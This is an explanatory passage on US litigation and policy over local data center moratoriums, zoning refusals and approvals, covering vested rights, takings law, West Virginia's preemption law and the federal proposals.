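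Under the consent judgment filed on October 15, 2025, Related Digital can build on 250 of the site's 575 acres. The company agreed to pay $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, limit noise to 55 decibels and use no water for cooling, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils". He also thought an industrial site would help protect the township from similar future claims.

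Pennsylvania's rule is tougher on local governments. Since the 1960s, its courts have been suspicious of any ordinance that completely excludes a lawful business. In *Exton Quarries* (1967), the state's supreme court struck down a township's ban on quarrying. A developer in Pennsylvania need only show that an ordinance excludes a use entirely, and the municipality must then justify the exclusion on grounds of public health, safety or welfare. Municipalities that plan jointly can divide uses among themselves, so each township doesn't need a site for every use.

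In both states, a town takes less risk by restricting data centers to a suitable industrial area than by banning them everywhere. A size limit may also help, since a town that allows small data centers has not excluded them completely. But a developer could argue, as Related Digital did, that the rules still exclude data centers in practice.

A temporary pause is easier to defend. Brian Connolly, who researches real estate at the University of Michigan, told Planet Detroit that courts tend to uphold moratoriums on emerging land uses unless municipalities extend them indefinitely. He was discussing a developer's suit against Gibraltar, Michigan, which he suspects was filed to get the city to negotiate.

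### Applications filed before the rules changed

A developer with vested rights can build under the old rules even after a council changes them. Some states grant those rights only to a developer who has a permit and has spent substantial money in reliance on it, while in others filing an application is enough. The difference matters most for the project that prompted a moratorium, because its developer has usually filed something by then.

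The company DC Blox planned a data center on industrial land next to the Nashville zoo. WPLN reported that the company applied for a building permit a few weeks before the city council took up new restrictions in July 2026, and that a recently amended Tennessee law may protect such applications from later rules. The council passed permanent data center regulations in late July.

Nashville's moratorium ended on December 1. Two days later, the zoo and a council member challenged the city's decision that the old rules allowed the data center. The zoning administrator, Joey Hargis, told the appeals board, "You can't change the rules midstream", although he said he loved the new ordinance and disliked the outcome. Elliott (2026), in *Nashville Zoo-area data center faces setback, but another appeal awaits*, reported that the dispute was not over. The mayor had also proposed using eminent domain,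 which lets the city force an owner to sell land. That might get around a vested right to build under the old rules, but the city would have to pay fair compensation.

A judge exempted a developer from the 12-month moratorium in Chatham County, North Carolina, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The moratorium, adopted on February 11, 2026, had blocked Eco TIP West LLC's pending 750 MW project on land zoned for heavy industry. In its *Complaint* (2026), the company accused the county of giving in to community pressure and asked the state court to declare the project exempt. The company said it had spent $11 million and already had vested rights, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). It also argued that the county had violated the state law on development moratoriums, according to Dixon's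 *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

Thor Equities, the developer in Urbana, Ohio, can point to even more encouragement from officials. It says the city annexed its site, rezoned it for manufacturing and changed the zoning code in April 2025 to permit data centers. The company then spent more than $19.6 million and applied for site plan approval in February 2026, according to Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project*. The city denied the application and adopted a 12-month moratorium. Thor sued in June over the proposed 460,000-square-foot data center, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026).

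### Taking property without compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the use of property severely enough. The Supreme Court applied this rule to moratoriums in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The landowners argued that a complete halt, even a temporary one, automatically entitled them to compensation.

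The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Owners can claim automatic compensation when a regulation permanently removes all economically beneficial use of their land, but during a temporary halt the land keeps value because they can use it later. For temporary halts, courts must instead weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action, a test from *Penn Central* (1978). The Court added that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but it set no maximum.

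Suppose a site is worth $40 million with a data center approved and $10 million as farmland. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, a one-year pause that only postpones the sale costs the owner about $3 million, or 7 percent of the higher value. A permanent ban costs the owner $30 million, or 75 percent, but the land can still be farmed. In *Penn Central*, the Court said that a loss of value alone does not prove a taking, citing a zoning law that had reduced land values by 75 percent.

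Most data center moratoriums should therefore survive a takings claim, since they block one use of the land, while Tahoe's halt blocked almost every use. Two of the longest, in Harvey County, Kansas, and Independence County, Arkansas, will last longer than Tahoe's 32 months. A judge may examine those two more closely, but landowners there can still farm or build something else.

The example also leaves out some of a developer's losses. RCM Hill said the moratorium threatened its ability to meet state requirements for requesting a grid connection. A developer who missed its chance to connect, or whose purchase contracts expired during a pause, could lose the entire project. That loss would strengthen a claim under the *Penn Central* test, but the court would still have to decide what property the developer had owned.

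DC Blox lost most of its first suit against Nashville on that question. The company sued in federal court in August, claiming that the city had imposed the moratorium hastily after news of its project came out and had violated its right to equal protection (Axios, *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium*, 2026). The judge largely dismissed the suit in October (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming. The judge also refused to suspend the moratorium but gave DC Blox 21 days to refile some claims (Byrom, *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, 2026). Another federal hearing was due in the first week of December (Focal News, *Nashville Data Center Moratorium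 Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge*, 2026).

### Residents who sue over approvals

Residents have sued to overturn approvals, and they seem to do best when officials have skipped a required review. On September 9, 2026, a judge halted a 330 MW data center in Imperial County, California, after the city of Imperial and the Sierra Club sued. The county had approved a merger of lots for the project, and the judge ruled that it should first have reviewed the whole project's environmental effects, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). Later that month, the county also lost its moratorium on data centers after a court found that it had too little evidence to justify the pause.

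Courts are less receptive to the argument that a council simply made a bad decision, and they defer to approvals as well as refusals. In Shreveport, Louisiana, the city council approved a $6 billion data center after the planning commission had refused it. The mayor of a neighboring town and several residents sued, but the judge dismissed the case in April 2026 and upheld the permit (Shreveport-Bossier Journal, *Court hearing held April 20 in challenge to Shreveport Amazon data center*, 2026). In November, a judge in Sangamon County, Illinois, dismissed that county's first data center lawsuit before trial, noting the county board's authority over zoning (Raju, *Judge dismisses county's first data center lawsuit*, 2026).

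A settlement is hard for residents to undo. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives near the Saline site, argued that the township had not voted publicly to settle and that the agreement amounted to a conditional rezoning, which the township's ordinance prohibits. The township replied that the minutes recording a closed-session vote were wrong, according to The Sun Times News (2026). The judge refused to let her join the case, but she and other residents had also filed a separate complaint, Planet Detroit reported.

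In Birmingham, Alabama, residents are challenging the city's decision to exempt a Nebius project from its moratorium. They argue that even if the original application falls under the old rules, the project should not be exempt from zoning forever, according to BirminghamWatch (2026).

Courts have also ruled on whether residents can put data centers to a vote. A Maryland judge blocked a referendum on Frederick County's data center zone because the county charter does not allow referendums on ordinances (Berg, 2026, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). In Edgerton, Kansas, the city sued two residents over a petition, signed by more than 200 people, to block large data centers. A judge dismissed the suit, according to Ledonne.

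### Results so far and open questions

The table lists the main suits by what the plaintiffs wanted to overturn.

| Place | Challenged decision | Main claim | Latest result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Refusal to rezone | Exclusion of a lawful use | Settlement allows the project | Planet Detroit |
| Hill County, Texas | Moratorium | No authority, taking of property | County repealed it before any ruling | K&L Gates |
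| Chatham County, North Carolina | Moratorium | Vested rights, violation of state moratorium law | Judge exempted the developer | Law360 |
| Imperial County, California | Moratorium | No proof of an immediate threat | Court struck it down | Dodd |
| Nashville, Tennessee | Moratorium | Equal protection | Largely dismissed, another hearing due in December | Akers |
| Urbana, Ohio | Permit denial and moratorium | Violation of state and local law | Suit filed in June 2026 | WYSO |
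| Imperial County, California | Approval | Missing environmental review | Judge overturned it | Bot Mutiny |
| Shreveport, Louisiana | Approval | Arbitrary decision | Judge upheld the permit | Shreveport-Bossier Journal |

Local governments gave way or lost in four of the five restriction cases with a result. But the list probably overstates developers' success, because suits that change something get more attention and a developer with a weak case may never file. Two of the four ended without a judge deciding the main issue.

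The Hill County repeal left open whether Texas counties can impose a moratorium, and the Saline settlement left open whether a Michigan township without industrial land must allow a data center. A ruling on either question could affect many other places. Even a township that would have won its case may settle if it can't afford to lose.

These cases also don't decide whether a local government can single out data centers while allowing other large industrial users. Courts normally uphold an economic regulation if it has a rational basis, and noise, water and power demand should provide one. Hexa Builders is testing the question in Monroe Township, New Jersey. It sued for $300 million, claiming violations of equal protection and free speech, after the township banned data centers and denied its application, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers*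 (2026). The case moved to federal court, and in late July the township asked for it to be dismissed, while Hexa wanted it returned to state court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026).

TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* notes that the developers' suits mostly dispute the powers of local leaders, so it is unclear how well they would work against a statewide pause. A state doesn't need another government to give it police power, so the argument used against Hill County would fail. But the pauses in New York and Texas came from governors, and a developer could argue that only the legislature can stop construction or grid connections.

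### West Virginia's ban on local limits

A legislature can override local refusals without a lawsuit. West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in April 2025, covers data centers that have at least 90 MW of computing equipment and enter service from July 2025, according to the State of West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025). Ninety megawatts would supply about 76,000 average homes. Smaller data centers, and any that the state's commerce secretary has not certified, remain under local rules.

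The West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* removes county and city control over zoning, noise, lighting, views, building permits and inspections for certified projects. Owners still have to follow the state building code and pay local service fees. The law also applies to certified microgrids, which are local power systems that can supply a data center. It expressly overrides home rule, so cities have no more say than counties.

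The legislature said it wanted uniform rules across the state, more jobs and new revenue for public services. It also cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review. Those national security concerns may justify encouraging data centers in general, but they are a weak reason to prevent counties from limiting data center noise.

Local officials objected to losing permitting power and tax revenue before the governor signed the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *West Virginia Data Center Bill Gets Local Pushback* (2025). One critic told WV MetroNews (2025) that data center projects were already in progress around the state without the law, and that counties had spent months or years courting them. Tony (2025), in *Input on data centers sought*, reported that the law diverts most of the property tax from these projects away from local bodies,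 which could cost counties and school districts millions of dollars. The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *West Virginia’s New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025) makes the same complaint. A bill in the 2026 session would have restored local control, according to BillTrack50, but the state's published code still bans it.

The Regulatory Review reports that several states limit what municipalities can do about data centers, but it names only West Virginia. Other states let local governments vote on permits but restrict their grounds for refusal or make them decide faster.

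Texas has a deadline of this kind. Two developers in Hood County claimed that their projects, Red and Yellow, had received automatic approval under the law because the county had not acted on their concept plans within 30 days. KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026) reports that a state judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 after the county argued that the deadline does not cover concept plans. The developers will appeal, according to court filings. Texas counties have little power to refuse data centers, and if the developers win, a county could also approve one by missing a deadline.

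Virginia's proposed three-year moratorium would override local governments in the opposite direction, by stopping counties from approving data centers that they want.

### Federal orders and bills

No federal law overriding local data center bans appears to have passed by early December 2026. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt many state laws on AI but exempt state laws on data center infrastructure. The exemption does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the draft could still affect how local governments approve data centers.

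The order also directed federal agencies to identify money they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and that part of the order has no exemption for data center laws. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says one would have been easy to add, according to The Regulatory Review. So an agency might try to treat a state moratorium as an AI law, although limiting where companies can build is very different from regulating how AI models behave.

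The administration's later National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence called for faster construction of AI infrastructure and asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. According to The Regulatory Review, the framework arguably leaves state data center laws alone. Neither administration document can cancel a town's zoning decision by itself. That would require an act of Congress or a federal rule based on one.

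Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national pause. Their bill covers AI data centers above 20 MW that use either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, along with facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. By July 2026 the bill had gained little support in Congress, partly because members of both parties feared falling behind China, according to Brookings. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also called for a national moratorium.

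A federal law written to protect communities could weaken stricter local rules. The AI Now Institute therefore suggests a clause that would let states and local governments exceed federal standards and would stop federal agencies from bypassing local land use reviews.

### Who should have the final decision

The case for local control is that the people who would live with the noise, traffic and loss of farmland can vote out the officials who decide. Local control also gives a town something to bargain with. Saline Township failed to keep the data center out, but its power over the rezoning helped it get a 55-decibel noise limit and $14 million. A West Virginia county could not impose that noise limit on a certified project, and the developer would have less reason to offer it.

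But small governments are often poorly equipped for these decisions. Tim Cywinski of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter told Inside Climate News that rural communities often lack the staff to analyze a data center's long-term effects. They can also be unable to afford to defend a refusal in court. A state has more experts and lawyers, and it can stop developers from pitting neighboring towns against each other.

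Supporters of state control have opposite goals. West Virginia's legislature wants projects to go ahead despite local objections, while the AI Now Institute wants states to prevent developers from escaping local bans. State control could therefore lead to more data centers or fewer, depending on who holds power. Federal control could also have either effect, because the administration wants faster construction and Sanders wants a halt.

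A state could decide the matters that cross local boundaries, such as power supply and shared rivers, and set minimum standards for noise while leaving towns to choose the sites. It could also pay for the towns' legal defense. But every town might refuse, even if the state as a whole needed the data centers. West Virginia avoids that problem, but its counties have to live with the largest data centers without being able to regulate them or keep most of the property tax.
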